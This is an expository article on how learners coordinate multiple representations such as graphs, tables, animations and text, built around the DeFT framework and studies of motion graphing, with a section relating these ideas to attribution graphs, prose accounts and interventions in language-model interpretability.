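# Coordinating multiple external representations of a single mechanism

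## One mechanism shown in several forms

An external representation is a display outside the head that stands for something, such as a text, diagram, table, equation or animation. Education researchers use the term "multiple external representations" for two or more of these presented together about the same subject. Most explanations of how something works use them. A biology textbook may put a drawing of the heart beside a paragraph on the path of the blood and a table of pressures, and its writers expect the reader to see that all three describe the same organ.

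Research on combining representations began by testing whether pictures beside text helped people understand or remember what they read. Ainsworth and Van Labeke's *Using a Multi-Representational Design Framework to Develop and Evaluate a Dynamic Simulation* describes how the research later widened to animations, sound, video and simulations. The results have been mixed throughout. A second representation can help a good deal, but learners often fail to connect it with the first. More recently, people who study the internals of neural networks have begun to publish explanations that describe one mechanism with a diagram, a written account and a set of experimental results. Nearly all the evidence on how readers cope with such combinations comes from education and cognitive science, so applying it to neural networks means inferring from how students learn other subjects.

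### A display and the thing it stands for

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes internal representations, which people store in their brains, from external ones, which they record on paper, a blackboard or some other medium. The psychologist Stephen Palmer (1978) distinguished the represented world, the thing itself, from the representing world, the display. On his analysis, a full description of a representation identifies both worlds, which aspects of the thing are represented, which aspects of the display represent them, and how the two correspond. *Applying the DeFT Framework to the Design of Multi-Representational Instructional Simulations* (Van Labeke and Ainsworth, 2001) used this analysis to lay out a whole teaching program, but the analysis works just as well on a single graph.

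*The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning* (Ainsworth, 2014) describes a screen from a program called SimQuest, on which a student moves sliders and watches what a simulated car does. An animation shows the car driving forward, and numerical displays give its current distance, velocity and acceleration. Three graphs plot the same quantities against time, with two earlier runs kept on view for comparison. Ainsworth gives no speed for the car, so suppose it starts from rest and accelerates at a steady 2 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds, its velocity is 2*t* metres per second and it has covered ½ × 2 × *t*² = *t*² metres.

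| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 2 |

At five seconds, the numerical displays read 25 for distance, 10 for velocity and 2 for acceleration. The distance graph is a curve that grows steeper, the velocity graph is a straight line that has climbed to 10, and the acceleration graph is a flat line at 2.

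In Palmer's terms, the represented world is the motion of an idealised car without friction. Each display on the screen is a representing world with its own rule of correspondence. On the velocity graph, height above the axis stands for speed and distance along the axis stands for time, but the thickness of the line has no meaning. In the animation, position across the screen stands for position along the road. A student who reads the graph by the animation's rule will misread it.

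Two displays can also carry the same information but take very different amounts of work to use. Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other without loss. His example is the sentence "Distance equals average velocity times time" and the same law in symbols, either of which gives 5 × 5 = 25 metres for the car. For computational equivalence, Larkin and Simon also require that every inference that is quick and easy from one representation is quick and easy from the other, and many pairs fail this test. A plot of the six distances in the table holds the same numbers as the column, but people see at once that the points lie on a smooth curve, which they would have to work out from the column. Simon also describes a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with a line that cuts it into two squares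 and a diagonal from corner to corner. To find out whether the two lines cross, someone who has the rectangle as a set of propositions must prove a theorem, and someone who has it as coordinates must solve a pair of simultaneous equations, but someone who has a drawing can see the answer. Ease also depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon point out that diagrams are largely useless to students who have not learned to draw physical conclusions from them. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the two concepts to a dispute in the 1970s over whether people have image-like representations in their minds.

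### The DeFT framework

Shaaron Ainsworth published a taxonomy of the purposes of multiple external representations in 1999. By 2001 she and Nicolas Van Labeke were presenting it at a conference as part of a larger framework called DeFT, for Design, Functions, Tasks. She refined the framework in a journal article, *DeFT* (Ainsworth, 2006), which offers it partly as a way to reconcile experiments with different results. Van Labeke and Ainsworth contrasted students who solved algebra word problems about twice as effectively with several representations as with one, and physics learners who received extra qualitative representations but showed no sign of using them. Because the studies differed in aims, materials and design, they were never likely to show whether several representations are generally better than one, and Ainsworth looks instead for the conditions under which a second representation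 helps.

DeFT's design parameters are choices that arise only when there is more than one representation. Ainsworth and Van Labeke list five. Number is the simplest, and the car screen has seven displays if each graph and each numerical readout counts as one. Distribution of information is how much the displays overlap, from all carrying the same content to no two sharing any. The car screen falls between these extremes. Its velocity readout repeats a single point of the velocity graph, but the acceleration graph doesn't show the starting velocity, since a flat line at 2 fits both a car starting from rest and one already moving at 30 metres per second. Form is the mix of representation types, such as text with pictures or pictures alone, and the computational properties that the mix gives the set. Sequence covers the order in which displays appear, when a new one is added, and whether the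 learner or the system decides.

The last item on the list is support for translation, or finding what in one representation corresponds to a given part or relation in another. A designer can leave the learner to do this unaided, highlight matching parts, or go as far as dynamic linking, in which a change to one on-screen representation appears at once in the others.

Van Labeke and Ainsworth built a program, DEMIST, in which an experimenter can vary these parameters systematically. It covers the rise and fall of predator and prey populations, which biologists already draw in many ways. For their first evaluation, Ainsworth and Van Labeke describe a set-up in which each unit offered eight to ten representations and learners could have at most five on the screen at once. Learners chose the order of the representations and when to swap them, and the displays were dynamically linked. DEMIST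 also has an intermediate level of support, in which a learner selects a point on a graph and the program picks out the matching row of the table without altering any value.

The three functions come from the 1999 taxonomy. Representations have a complementary function when each provides information the other lacks or makes different inferences easy, as when a student reads the car's present speed from a numerical display and its trend from a graph. They have a constraining function when one rules out misreadings of another. For example, a student who sees the car pulling away is less likely to mistake a flat acceleration line for a car standing still. They have a constructing function when relating them gives a student an understanding that none of them gives alone, such as why the slope of the distance graph and the height of the velocity graph are both 10 at five seconds.

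A combination of displays can serve several of these functions at once, and Ainsworth stresses in her 2014 chapter that the function depends on what the learner already knows and is trying to do. For example, a student may not remember whether speed on a velocity graph is the height of the line or its slope. If the height at five seconds is 10, the slope is 2, and the numerical display shows 10, the student can tell that speed is the height. A student who reads such graphs fluently gets only the current value from the same display. A display may therefore serve a different function from the one its designer intended, or none.

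The tasks are what the learner must do. According to Ainsworth and Van Labeke, the learner must first understand each representation's format and operators. A graph's format is its axes, labels and lines, and its operators are the procedures for getting information from it, such as finding a gradient, a maximum or an intercept. The learner must then relate the representation to the subject by knowing which operator answers which question. For example, the graph's height gives the car's velocity, and its gradient gives the car's acceleration. A student has to do this while still learning what acceleration is, without an engineer's sound knowledge of motion.

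Learners who can choose between displays must also judge which one suits the problem. Those who construct their own representation may get it wrong, though people generally find their own drawings easier to interpret. There is also evidence that some learners make correct inferences from incorrect drawings.

Translating between representations is the only task unique to using several of them, and many studies have found that learners do it badly. How much that matters depends on the function the representations serve. Ainsworth holds that the complementary function does not require learners to relate the representations, but the constraining and constructing functions do. When the representations are complementary, a student can use the readout for one question and the graph for another, and do well on both, without knowing how the two are connected.

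### Terms for explanations of neural networks

The neural networks discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model splits its prompt, the text it is given, into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts the tokens into long lists of numbers and passes these through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. The last layer produces a score for every token that might come next. The numbers in between are the model's internal activity, and anyone with a copy of the model can inspect all of them. Birardi and Paulo (2026) state in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that researchers know the precise computations but find them too complicated to interpret.

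A feature is a unit of a network's internal activity, found by a decomposition method and often labelled in words. In the common methods, researchers train a second network to reproduce the first network's activity from a large set of units, with training that pushes it to use only a few at a time. They hope that each unit will then correspond to something a person can recognise. Birardi and Paulo work with a public set of about 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with 26 layers. If a feature becomes active whenever a text mentions Texas, they name it "Texas".

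Such names are interpretations, and easy to get wrong. One feature in the study was active on the word "is" in the original prompt, and looked like a detector for that word. When Birardi and Paulo tried it on other sentences, it was also active on "the" and "as". In every case the next word was "capital", so "Say (capital)" was the better name.

An attribution graph is a diagram of estimated influences among input tokens, features and outputs for one prompt. The prompt's tokens usually sit at the bottom and the predicted next token at the top, with features in between and lines for the influences. Researchers compute the estimates in a simplified stand-in for the model. The stand-in is built from features and holds fixed the model's attention, which moves information from one token to another. A short factual prompt to Gemma-2-2B routinely produces a graph with 600 to 5,000 features, and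 Birardi and Paulo cite a report that an experienced reader needs about two hours for each prompt.

To make a graph readable, researchers combine features that seem to play the same role into one labelled node, called a supernode. People usually group the features by hand, but Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules. In one graph, for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their rules place 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Features that fit no group are left out, so a diagram of supernodes shows only a selection of the graph's features.

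A prose account is a written explanation of the steps by which a mechanism produces its result. For the Dallas prompt, the account might be that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin. In an intervention, an experimenter changes a model's internal activity and records the effect on its later activity or output. For example, the experimenter might suppress the features labelled for one state, amplify those labelled for another, and check whether the model now names the second state's capital.

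Researchers publish a graph of supernodes, a prose account and intervention results together because each is weak where another is stronger. The graph shows many possible routes from prompt to answer, but it is computed from a stand-in for the model, and people chose its labels. The prose account describes one route and states a definite order of steps, which a reader would struggle to extract from the graph, but it reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. Plausible labels offer little reassurance, because Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Birardi and Paulo, found that automatic interpretability scores for features can be similar for a trained network and for one whose weights are still random.

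Interventions change the model itself, and in Birardi and Paulo's experiments attention can change in response. If the features labelled "Texas" play the role described in the prose account, replacing them with another state's features should change the answer in a predictable way. But a large change to almost any influential part of the model could also change the answer, so Birardi and Paulo repeat each swap with random features, matched in number and in their spread over the layers, and with features chosen only for their influence in the graph. On its own, a successful swap shows that certain features matter to the answer, but not how they affect it.

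Readers of such a publication have to work out how its representations correspond. "Texas" is a word in a sentence, a box in a diagram and a set of suppressed features, and the argument holds only if all three refer to the same thing in the model. The student with the car has a similar task, but DeFT rests on studies of people learning subjects such as mathematics and science, so applying it to readers of attribution graphs is an inference. The readers' task is harder in one way, because the student can check the displays against a car whose motion follows a known equation. Nobody has an equivalent equation for a language model.

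## Combining representations for their different strengths

The complementary function is the easiest of DeFT's three for a reader to benefit from. Displays complement each other when they carry different information, as the car's numerical readouts do, or when they make different inferences easy from the same information. Ainsworth found plenty of research on displays that make different inferences easy but much less on displays that carry different information, partly because researchers who want to measure ease of inference try to hold the information constant.

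### The same information in different forms

The designer could delete the car's acceleration graph without losing information, because acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes and can be worked out from the velocity graph. But a student who wanted the acceleration at three seconds would then have to find the slope of the velocity graph instead of reading the value directly.

| Display | How the student gets the acceleration at three seconds |
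|---|---|
| Acceleration graph | Read the height of the line: 2 |
| Velocity graph | Read 4 at two seconds and 8 at four seconds, then divide the rise by the time: (8 − 4) ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Distance graph | Read 4, 9 and 16 at two, three and four seconds. The car covered 5 metres in one second and 7 in the next, so it gained 7 − 5 = 2 |

Calculation can also magnify mistakes. If the student misreads the distance at three seconds as 9.5 metres, the two gaps become 5.5 and 6.5, and the calculated acceleration is 1, half its true value. Ainsworth similarly says that working out the gradient of the velocity graph is slower and more error-prone than reading a flat line.

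Which of the three graphs is best depends on what the student wants to know. To find the distance covered in the first five seconds, the student can read 25 metres directly off the distance graph. With the velocity graph, the student has to calculate the area under the line, ½ × 5 × 10. With the acceleration graph, the student can work out the distance only if they also know the starting speed.

A diagram can put related things close together, so the reader can find and recognise them by looking instead of reasoning. Cheng (2016) cites an experiment on a mechanics problem from Larkin and Simon's paper in which diagrams had a six-fold advantage over sentences. But people tend to assume that graphical displays are inherently superior, a belief that Green and colleagues (1991) called "graphical superlativism" and that Ainsworth warns against. She cites work by Meyer, Shinar and Leiser (1997)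 in which tables were often more efficient than graphs for reading exact values, comparing values and finding the highest or lowest. The best choice among graphs also depends on the task. Pie charts, which many designers dislike, can work better than bar charts for complex comparisons.

An experiment that varies both the display and the task can show this dependence directly. Bibby and Payne (1993) report four such experiments in *Internalization and the Use Specificity of Device Knowledge*. Different groups learned about a simple device from instructions that gave equivalent information in different forms. According to Ainsworth's summary, participants who had studied tables and diagrams were faster at identifying faulty components, while those who had studied verbal rules were faster at finding misaligned switches. Psychologists call this pattern, in which the faster group depends on the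 task, a crossover.

Bibby and Payne then tried to eliminate the crossover. In their first experiment, it persisted after participants had memorised the instructions and given them up, so it can't have come only from how quickly people could look things up on the page. It also persisted after considerable experience of using the device. It disappeared only when participants had enough practice with the particular types of question, and a new crossover appeared when Bibby and Payne then introduced new problems. They suggest that people may overcome the disadvantages of their original instructions only by adopting a separate strategy for each task. If so, someone who learned from an ill-suited form can catch up on familiar questions and still be slow on unfamiliar ones.

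Two pictures can also have different strengths. Schnotz and Kürschner (2008), whose study Ainsworth also reviews, compared people who learned from rectangular pictures, which laid the earth out along a time axis, with people who learned similar information from circular ones. Neither group did better overall, but the rectangle group was better at questions about time differences and the circle group at questions about travelling round the world. A plausible reason is that a time difference is a length along the rectangle, while a journey round the world is a closed loop on the circle. On the rectangle, the traveller leaves by one edge and comes back in at the other.

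A designer can't assume that readers will ignore a picture they don't need. In *Construction and interference in learning from multiple representation*, Schnotz and Bannert (2003) randomly assigned sixty university students to study a hypertext alone or the same hypertext with one of two kinds of graphics. The structure of the graphics affected the structure of the students' mental models, their internal pictures of how the subject fits together. Schnotz and Bannert conclude that graphics suited to the task may support learning, but that unsuitable ones may interfere with it.

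The choice of display can even affect what readers think the data describe. According to Ainsworth, line graphs help people judge trends, and bar charts help them read individual points. Zacks and Tversky (1999) found that people describe trends in a line graph even when the data are clearly discrete. For example, if a line joins the average marks of three unrelated schools, some readers will describe a rise or fall from one school to the next, though there are no values between the schools.

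### What people do with more than one display

A crossover is a good reason to offer both forms. But the experiments compared one form with another, so they don't show that people who have both will use each for its strengths. Testing that requires giving some learners both forms.

Hegarty and Just (1993) gave learners simple drawings of pulley systems, text descriptions of them, or both. Ainsworth reports that learners with both scored significantly higher on comprehension tasks about kinematics (how the parts move), but not on tasks about configuration (how the parts are arranged). This fits the idea of complementary strengths. A drawing shows which rope runs over which wheel, so a reader who needs only the arrangement may have little use for the text. A still drawing doesn't show motion, but a text can state that pulling the rope turns the upper pulley and lifts the weight.

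The pulley result is an imperfect example of the complementary function. To use the text's statement about the upper pulley, a learner probably has to find it in the drawing. The gain on motion may therefore have come from connecting the two displays, and scores alone aren't enough to tell whether learners connected them or used each separately.

Parnafes and diSessa (2004) recorded pairs of students talking through problems in NumberSpeed, a program about motion. The program shows an animation of racing turtles with their current positions and velocities, and a list of positions and velocities at successive times. Students tended to satisfy one condition of the problem at a time when they used the list, but to form a qualitative plan that dealt with several conditions together when they used the animation. Both approaches proved useful, and the students cycled between them.

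Stieff, Hegarty and Deslongchamps (2011) studied how students choose when they have more displays available. They built three interactive visualisations for teaching molecular mechanics, which uses simple mathematical models to calculate how molecules behave. Each visualisation showed four displays: a general equation, a worked numerical example of it, a graph of it, and a ball-and-stick model of the molecule. The tasks required different combinations of displays, and the researchers recorded what students said and where they looked. Most students chose well, using the ball-and-stick model for three-dimensional spatial relationships and relying more on the graph for two-dimensional ones.

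But the students rarely chose the equation, even for tasks where it would have been useful. A standard equation in molecular mechanics gives the energy of a stretched bond as ½*k*(*r* − *r*₀)², where *r* is the bond's length, *r*₀ its resting length and *k* its stiffness. A graph drawn for one bond shows how the energy climbs as the bond stretches. A student can see from the equation that doubling the stiffness doubles the energy at every length, but would need a second graph to see this graphically. Students who skip the equation miss such inferences, and a teacher may not notice because the students do well with the other three displays.

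### When to split information

A designer with several facts to convey can give each its own display or combine them in one. Each separate display is simpler to read, but there are more of them, and a reader who needs the facts together has to combine them. Ainsworth reviews two experiments on this choice, both of which she worked on, and their results differed.

In the earlier experiment, Ainsworth, Bibby and Wood (1997) studied primary school children learning to estimate the answers to calculations. The children received feedback on the direction and size of each error. Suppose a child estimates 19 × 31 as 20 × 30 = 600. The exact answer is 589, so the estimate is too high, and it is out by about 2 per cent. Children who saw these two facts in separate displays improved their understanding of estimation faster than those who saw both in a single, more complex display.

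Children can't cope with every set of separate displays, however. *Designing and evaluating multi-representational learning environments for primary mathematics*, Ainsworth's doctoral thesis of the same year, covers three experiments with CENTS, a program for teaching estimation. When the displays were too difficult to coordinate, the children either failed to get better at understanding the accuracy of their estimates or concentrated on one display. The way the program distributed information across displays also changed how children used them. Ainsworth concluded that a designer can't predict the effect of a combination by studying each display on its own.

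*The Interaction between Informational and Computational Properties of External Representations on Problem-Solving and Learning* (Ainsworth and Peevers, 2003) reports a later experiment in which people had to work out the best way to operate a complex device. The instructions were tables, text or diagrams, presented either as one complex display or as four simpler ones. Ainsworth describes the results as not straightforward. People with text, and people with the single complex display, were more likely to find the best solution, but they also spent significantly longer studying the instructions. Ainsworth and Peevers concluded that the task required people to integrate the information, and that splitting it added to their work.

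The study times complicate that explanation. People with a single display took longer than people with four, whereas one might expect the reverse if splitting creates extra work. Perhaps the people with four displays stopped before they had put everything together. Or perhaps text and complex displays make people read more slowly, and slower reading led to better solutions whether or not anyone had merged the information beforehand. An experiment that gave everyone the same study time could help separate these possibilities.

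To reconcile the two results, Ainsworth proposes that splitting suits tasks whose parts learners can take in sequence, and that merging suits tasks whose parts they must consider together. A child can ask whether an estimate was too high and then how far out it was, but someone looking for the best way to run a device has to weigh all the instructions at once. She says there is too little research for firm conclusions, and because she formed the idea to explain these two results, they can't also test it. The experiments also differed in subject, number of displays and measure of success, any of which might explain why they disagree.

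The car example could provide a fairer test, because the same facts can support both kinds of task. Suppose a student must say how fast the car is going at four seconds and how far it has gone. With separate graphs this takes two independent readings, 8 metres per second and 16 metres. If the question is instead how far the car has gone when it reaches 6 metres per second, the student must find 6 on the velocity graph, note that the time is three seconds, and then find three seconds on the distance graph to read 9 metres. A single graph of velocity against distance would give the answer in one reading. If Ainsworth's proposal is right, students with separate graphs will do at least as well on the question about four seconds and worse on the question about 6 metres per second. Researchers could check this without changing the subject or the age group by giving both questions to the same students.

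The car example also shows that merging can be done well or badly. The table in the previous section combines distance, velocity and acceleration, so a student can find the row with a velocity of 6 and read the distance beside it. Ainsworth notes that tables accommodate different units easily and that many graphs do not. If the designer drew the distance and velocity curves on one set of axes, the curves would cross at two seconds, where both have the value 4. The crossing means nothing, because distance is in metres and velocity is in metres per second, but a student could easily mistake it for an important moment in the car's journey. So even when a task needs integration, merging helps only if a single form can hold the information without suggesting anything false.

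Zhang (1996) gives a more general reason for keeping some information in separate displays. He argues that a display should match the kind of scale its data have. Names of categories have no order, ranks have an order but no fixed distances, and temperatures have both. People read too much into a display that has more structure than its data, such as a graph with a line joining unrelated schools, and if it has less, they must remember what it leaves out. When a subject mixes several kinds of data, matching them all may take several displays. Ainsworth thinks this applies to looking up and comparing values, but is less sure that it applies to integrating information.

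Some information is hard to show visually. Bivall, Ainsworth and Tibell (2011) taught postgraduate biochemists how proteins recognise the smaller molecules that bind to them. There is no simple way to draw the random element of this process, so the researchers let some students feel the attraction and repulsion between the molecules through a device that pushed back on the hand. Those students learned more about the interactions and tended to show fewer misconceptions. They also had information that the others lacked, so the result supports adding that information but doesn't show whether splitting information across representations works better than merging it into one.

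### Choosing a display without connecting it to the others

Complementary displays can work without translation because many questions can be answered from one display alone. A student can read the speed correctly from the velocity graph even if they misunderstand the distance graph. As Ainsworth points out, students can learn to read the two graphs separately.

How far this holds depends on the question as well as the displays. The question about 6 metres per second uses the same two graphs as the question about four seconds, but to answer it the student must match a time on one graph with the same time on the other, which is a very simple form of translation. The student must also know that the displays describe the same thing. The SimQuest screen keeps two earlier runs on view, so a student could read both values correctly but take the velocity from the current run and the distance from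 an earlier one.

Choosing a representation also takes knowledge, since a student who wants the acceleration must know which graphs can supply it and have some idea which route will be quicker. Cox argues in *Representation construction, externalised cognition and individual differences* that good reasoning with a display depends on the display's properties, how well it matches the task, and what the person brings to it, such as prior knowledge. Any of these could explain why the chemistry students avoided equations. They may have found equations hard to read, or not recognised the questions that an equation answers well. If they could not read equations fluently, picking another display may even have been sensible, because a slower method is better when the student would get the faster one wrong.

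In *Examining experts' recommendations of representational systems for problem solving*, Stockdill, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that novices find it difficult to choose a representation and must turn to experts. They asked high school mathematics teachers to rank representations by suitability, both in general and for a student with a given profile. A ranking for a particular student may need revising as the student learns, because practice changes which displays are easy to use. In Bibby and Payne's experiments, a form of instruction that slowed people down on a type of question at first no longer did so after enough practice.

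Ainsworth advises designers to use the fewest displays that will meet the teaching goal. Each added display gives learners more to master, and some learners won't look at it at all. She doesn't mean that one display is always enough or that designers should merge everything.

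## Using one representation to limit misreadings of another

A second display can also show readers that they have misread the first. This is the constraining function, and Ainsworth and Van Labeke describe two ways to achieve it. A designer can put a familiar display beside an unfamiliar one, so that readers' understanding of the familiar display limits how they interpret the other, or pair a vague display with a more specific one to settle questions the vague one leaves open.

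### Settling what a sentence leaves open

Ainsworth and Van Labeke's example of a vague display is the sentence "the knife is beside the fork", which fits a knife on either side. A drawing of the same table must show the knife on the left or the right, so a reader who has both the sentence and the drawing can rule out one arrangement. A drawing rules out more arrangements when there are more objects. "The knife, the fork and the spoon lie in a row" fits six orders, and a drawing shows one of them.

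Stenning and Oberlander (1995) used the term specificity for the way a form of representation forces its user to settle certain kinds of information. For example, a drawing of two objects has to show where they are relative to each other, while a sentence can mention them without giving their positions. They argued that this limit on abstraction is part of what makes diagrams easy to reason with, because a reader who sees one arrangement has fewer possibilities to keep track of.

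A drawing's specificity can also mislead. Suppose the sentence is part of a rule for laying any table, and the knife can go on either side. A reader who takes the drawing literally will conclude that it belongs on the right. The illustrator also had to choose how many prongs to give the fork, and a reader may wonder whether the number matters. A specific display is therefore a good constraint only when the writer had one case in mind, not many.

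"The car covered 16 metres in four seconds" fits both the steady acceleration from rest in the first section and a steady speed of 4 metres per second. A distance-time graph has to show one or the other, as a curve that grows steeper or as a straight line. Text can also be the more specific representation. A prose account that gives the steps in one order could settle the order when an attribution graph leaves it open, though this is an inference from work on ordinary text and drawings.

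### A level line beside a moving car

The evidence Ainsworth reviews on the constraining function is about familiar or simple displays that support harder ones. In SimQuest, the animation of the car is the familiar display and the graphs are the harder ones. Suppose the car reaches 10 metres per second at five seconds and then stops accelerating. The line on the velocity graph climbs to 10 and then levels off. Some students will understandably think the car has stopped, because a level line on a distance graph would mean that.

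The animation shows the car still moving, from 25 metres at five seconds to 35 at six and 45 at seven. If the car were stationary, it would have stayed at 25 metres, so the student has a reason to give up that reading. Ainsworth mentions two more misreadings of velocity graphs that an animation might prevent in the same way.

| Line on the velocity graph | Misreading | What the student can see in the animation |
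|---|---|---|
| Level, above zero | The car is standing still | The car covers the same distance every second |
| Falling, but still above zero | The car is going backwards | The car moves forward, covering less distance every second |
| Rising to a peak, then falling | The car is slowing down over the top of a hill | The car moves fastest at the moment of the peak |

The constraining function depends on translation, because the student notices the contradiction only if they know which part of the animation the line describes. The level stretch describes the car's motion after the fifth second. A student who watches the whole run and then turns to the graph could match that stretch to the time after the run ended, when the car on the screen was still, and see no contradiction.

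Even a student who matches the moments correctly learns only that one reading is wrong. The student could still take the line to mean "the car is driving along a level road," which also fits the animation but is just as mistaken. To read the line correctly, the student needs to know that height on the graph stands for speed.

A student can understand an event well and still graph it incorrectly. *Graphing Misinterpretations and Microcomputer-Based Laboratory Instruction, with Emphasis on Kinematics* describes an interview in which Murphy asked a student, Ann, to graph her distance from home during a walk to a cash machine and back. Ann brought the line back to its starting point because the walk ended where it began. She understood the walk but had drawn something like a map of it. She corrected the graph after Murphy pointed out that she had labelled the horizontal axis "time".

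### Graphs drawn while pupils move

In the 1980s, researchers began to pair graphs with motion in microcomputer-based laboratories. A sensor measures the distance to a pupil walking back and forth, and a computer plots that distance as the pupil moves. Ainsworth treats these studies as evidence for the constraining function. But the pupil's motion is what the graph represents, not a second external representation, so the studies test whether an event can constrain how pupils read a graph. An animation might not work as well.

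*The impact of microcomputer-based labs on children's ability to interpret graphs* (Mokros and Tinker, 1987) reports a three-month study of middle school pupils who used such labs. The lessons covered science topics, not graphs, yet the pupils improved significantly on 16 graphing questions. According to Murphy, they scored lowest at first, and then gained most, on questions where the graph looked unlike the event. A constraint should help most on such questions, because a pupil who treats the graph as a picture will get them wrong.

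The gain is hard to interpret, however. Murphy classes the study as descriptive rather than comparative, so some of the improvement might have come from three months of ordinary lessons. Of the four reasons Mokros and Tinker suggest for the equipment's success, only the real-time pairing of events with their graphs is a constraint in Ainsworth's sense. The other three are that the equipment engages several senses, gives pupils genuine scientific experience, and spares them the drudgery of plotting.

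Berg and Phillips (1994) doubted that such pupils acquire a lasting ability to interpret graphs, and thought they might simply recall the right graph from the lab. A study in Murphy's review is partial evidence against this. Linn, Layman and Nachmias (1987) gave 240 eighth-grade pupils eighteen weeks of live graphing in chemistry and temperature. The pupils became significantly better at reading graphs of motion, which the lessons had not covered, though they improved less on these than on the topics they had studied. But the lessons also emphasised graphing skills, so that teaching may explain some of the improvement.

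Brasell (1987), in *The effect of real-time laboratory graphing on learning graphic representations*, studied the timing of the graph. Murphy describes four groups of high school students in the experiment. One only took the tests, and another did pencil-and-paper work. A third moved in front of the sensor and watched the graph grow as they moved. The fourth used the same equipment, but their graph appeared about 20 to 30 seconds later, after the motion was over.

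After one hour of instruction, the students with the live graph did significantly better than every other group, including the one with the delay. Brasell estimated that live display accounted for about 90 per cent of the equipment's advantage over pencil and paper. This fits the condition that readers must see which part of the event a line describes. A student who sees the line rise while stepping back doesn't have to work out which step produced the rise. With a delay, the student has to remember the order and timing of several movements and match them to a finished line.

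But most of the difference was on questions about distance. On questions about velocity, the live group's lead was smaller and not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little evidence that a student will stop misreading a level velocity line. Brasell had expected this because many students confuse distance with velocity, and she thought the lesson was too short to change that.

Longer instruction may work better. Thornton and Sokoloff (1990) taught motion to 1,500 college and university students. Beforehand, they asked students to pick the velocity graph of an object moving at a steady speed, which is a level line. The most common choice was a diagonal line, although more than 90 per cent of the students could answer questions about distance graphs. Students who only attended lectures made about as many errors on velocity questions afterwards as students had made before. Those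 who also used live graphs made far fewer. However, they had lab sessions on top of the lectures, and Murphy's account does not separate the effect of the live graphs from that of the extra time spent on the subject.

### Replayed motion beside a graph

A student using SimQuest watches a car on a screen instead of walking. The closest test of this arrangement is Beichner's (1990) *The Effect of Simultaneous Motion Presentation and Graph Generation*, which involved 237 physics students from three high schools and two colleges. Some used a program that replayed a video of a thrown object while graphing its position and speed beside it. Others measured stroboscopic photographs of a similar throw and plotted the graphs by hand. A small group took the tests without doing either.

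Beichner expected students who saw the replay to score higher than those in the traditional lab on a test of reading motion graphs, but their advantage was not statistically significant. He concluded that seeing an event beside its graph might not be what makes live graphing work. Perhaps students need to control the motion, or to feel it in their own bodies.

That conclusion goes further than one experiment can support. Students in the labs answered an average of 12.2 of the 24 questions correctly before the two-hour lab and 13.0 afterwards. A gain of less than one question leaves little room for one display to beat another. Beichner also points out that the traditional groups did a lot of calculation, which may have taught them a good deal by itself. He had no group that used a motion sensor, so he had to compare his students with those in other studies. He suggested comparing the two methods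 directly.

Brungardt and Zollman (1995) gave thirty high school students four lessons with videos of sport. According to Murphy, half saw the graph drawn as the video replayed, and half saw it several minutes after the replay. The two groups did not differ significantly. With about fifteen students in each group, the study would probably have missed any effect that wasn't large, though the result agrees with Beichner's.

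These studies support live graphing of a pupil's own movement much more strongly than on-screen animation. Murphy notes that students in front of a sensor both control the motion and feel it, so it is unclear which matters. She suggests giving students control by some less physical means. The sliders in SimQuest would do this, as would the controls in many programs used to study dynamic linking. If students learn as much by moving a slider as by walking, then controlling the motion is enough, even without feeling it.

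### Two displays of cell division

In the car example, the concrete display supports the abstract one. Biology teachers may need the reverse when they teach mitosis, in which a cell's duplicated chromosomes separate into two sets. The chromosomes may be crowded and hard to tell apart under a microscope, but a schematic animation can show a few of them in clear outline. Because the animation is easier to understand, it should constrain how students interpret the microscope view.

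In a study Ainsworth describes, Scheiter, Gerjets, Huk, Imhof and Kammerer (2009) taught students about mitosis with schematic or realistic dynamic displays. They also tested whether seeing the schematic display first would guide students through the realistic one and so help them recognise the phases in microscope images. The realistic display had no advantage on any task, and combining it with the schematic one did not improve learning.

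Ainsworth offers two explanations. The schematic display may have been sufficient for the tasks, so that the realistic one added nothing. Or the students may not have seen how the two were related, and so could not use the schematic display to interpret the realistic one.

If the schematic display was enough, the designer can leave the realistic one out. If students failed to connect the two, the designer should keep both and help students match each chromosome in the drawing with the same chromosome in the realistic display. Test scores at the end of the lesson can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers could ask students to point out matching structures in the two displays. If students did this easily and still gained nothing from having both, that would suggest the schematic display was enough. If they couldn't do it, that would suggest they had failed to connect the displays.

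### When the familiar display stops helping

Readers use what they know about a familiar object to interpret a display of it, but some of that knowledge may not apply to the model. Ainsworth's example is friction, which the SimQuest model leaves out. Once the simulated car reaches 10 metres per second and stops accelerating, it keeps that speed and covers 50 metres in the next five seconds. A real car would slow down as it coasted; if it lost 1 metre per second every second, it would cover 37.5 metres in the same time and end at 5 metres per second.

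A student who thinks of real cars will expect the velocity line to fall. When it stays level, the student may decide that the graph is wrong or that the engine is still pushing the car. Animating a puck on smooth ice instead would make students less likely to assume friction, but fewer of them know how a puck moves.

A constraint also becomes unnecessary once a student reads the harder display fluently. DeFT predicts an expertise reversal effect, in which support that helps novices is useless to experts or even hinders them. Ainsworth predicts this only for the constraining function, since experts can still use complementary displays and learn by relating displays to one another.

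Prain and Waldrip (2006) studied science teachers who used drawings, writing, role play and physical circuits to teach topics such as electricity. They found that students with weaker underlying knowledge did not always benefit when one representation limited how they could interpret another. Madden, Jones and Rahm (2011) observed that many undergraduate chemistry students preferred to work with a single representation. As these students became more proficient, they began to use new representations and interpreted them with the help of a familiar one. A constraint may therefore help most when a student knows enough to connect the two representations but can't yet read the harder one alone.

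Ainsworth suggests that designers might remove constraining displays as learners gain expertise. A teacher could decide when to do this by hiding the animation and asking what the car is doing while the velocity line is level. A student who answers "moving at a steady speed" no longer needs the animation for that question, but may still need it when the line begins to fall.

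## Building deeper understanding by comparing representations

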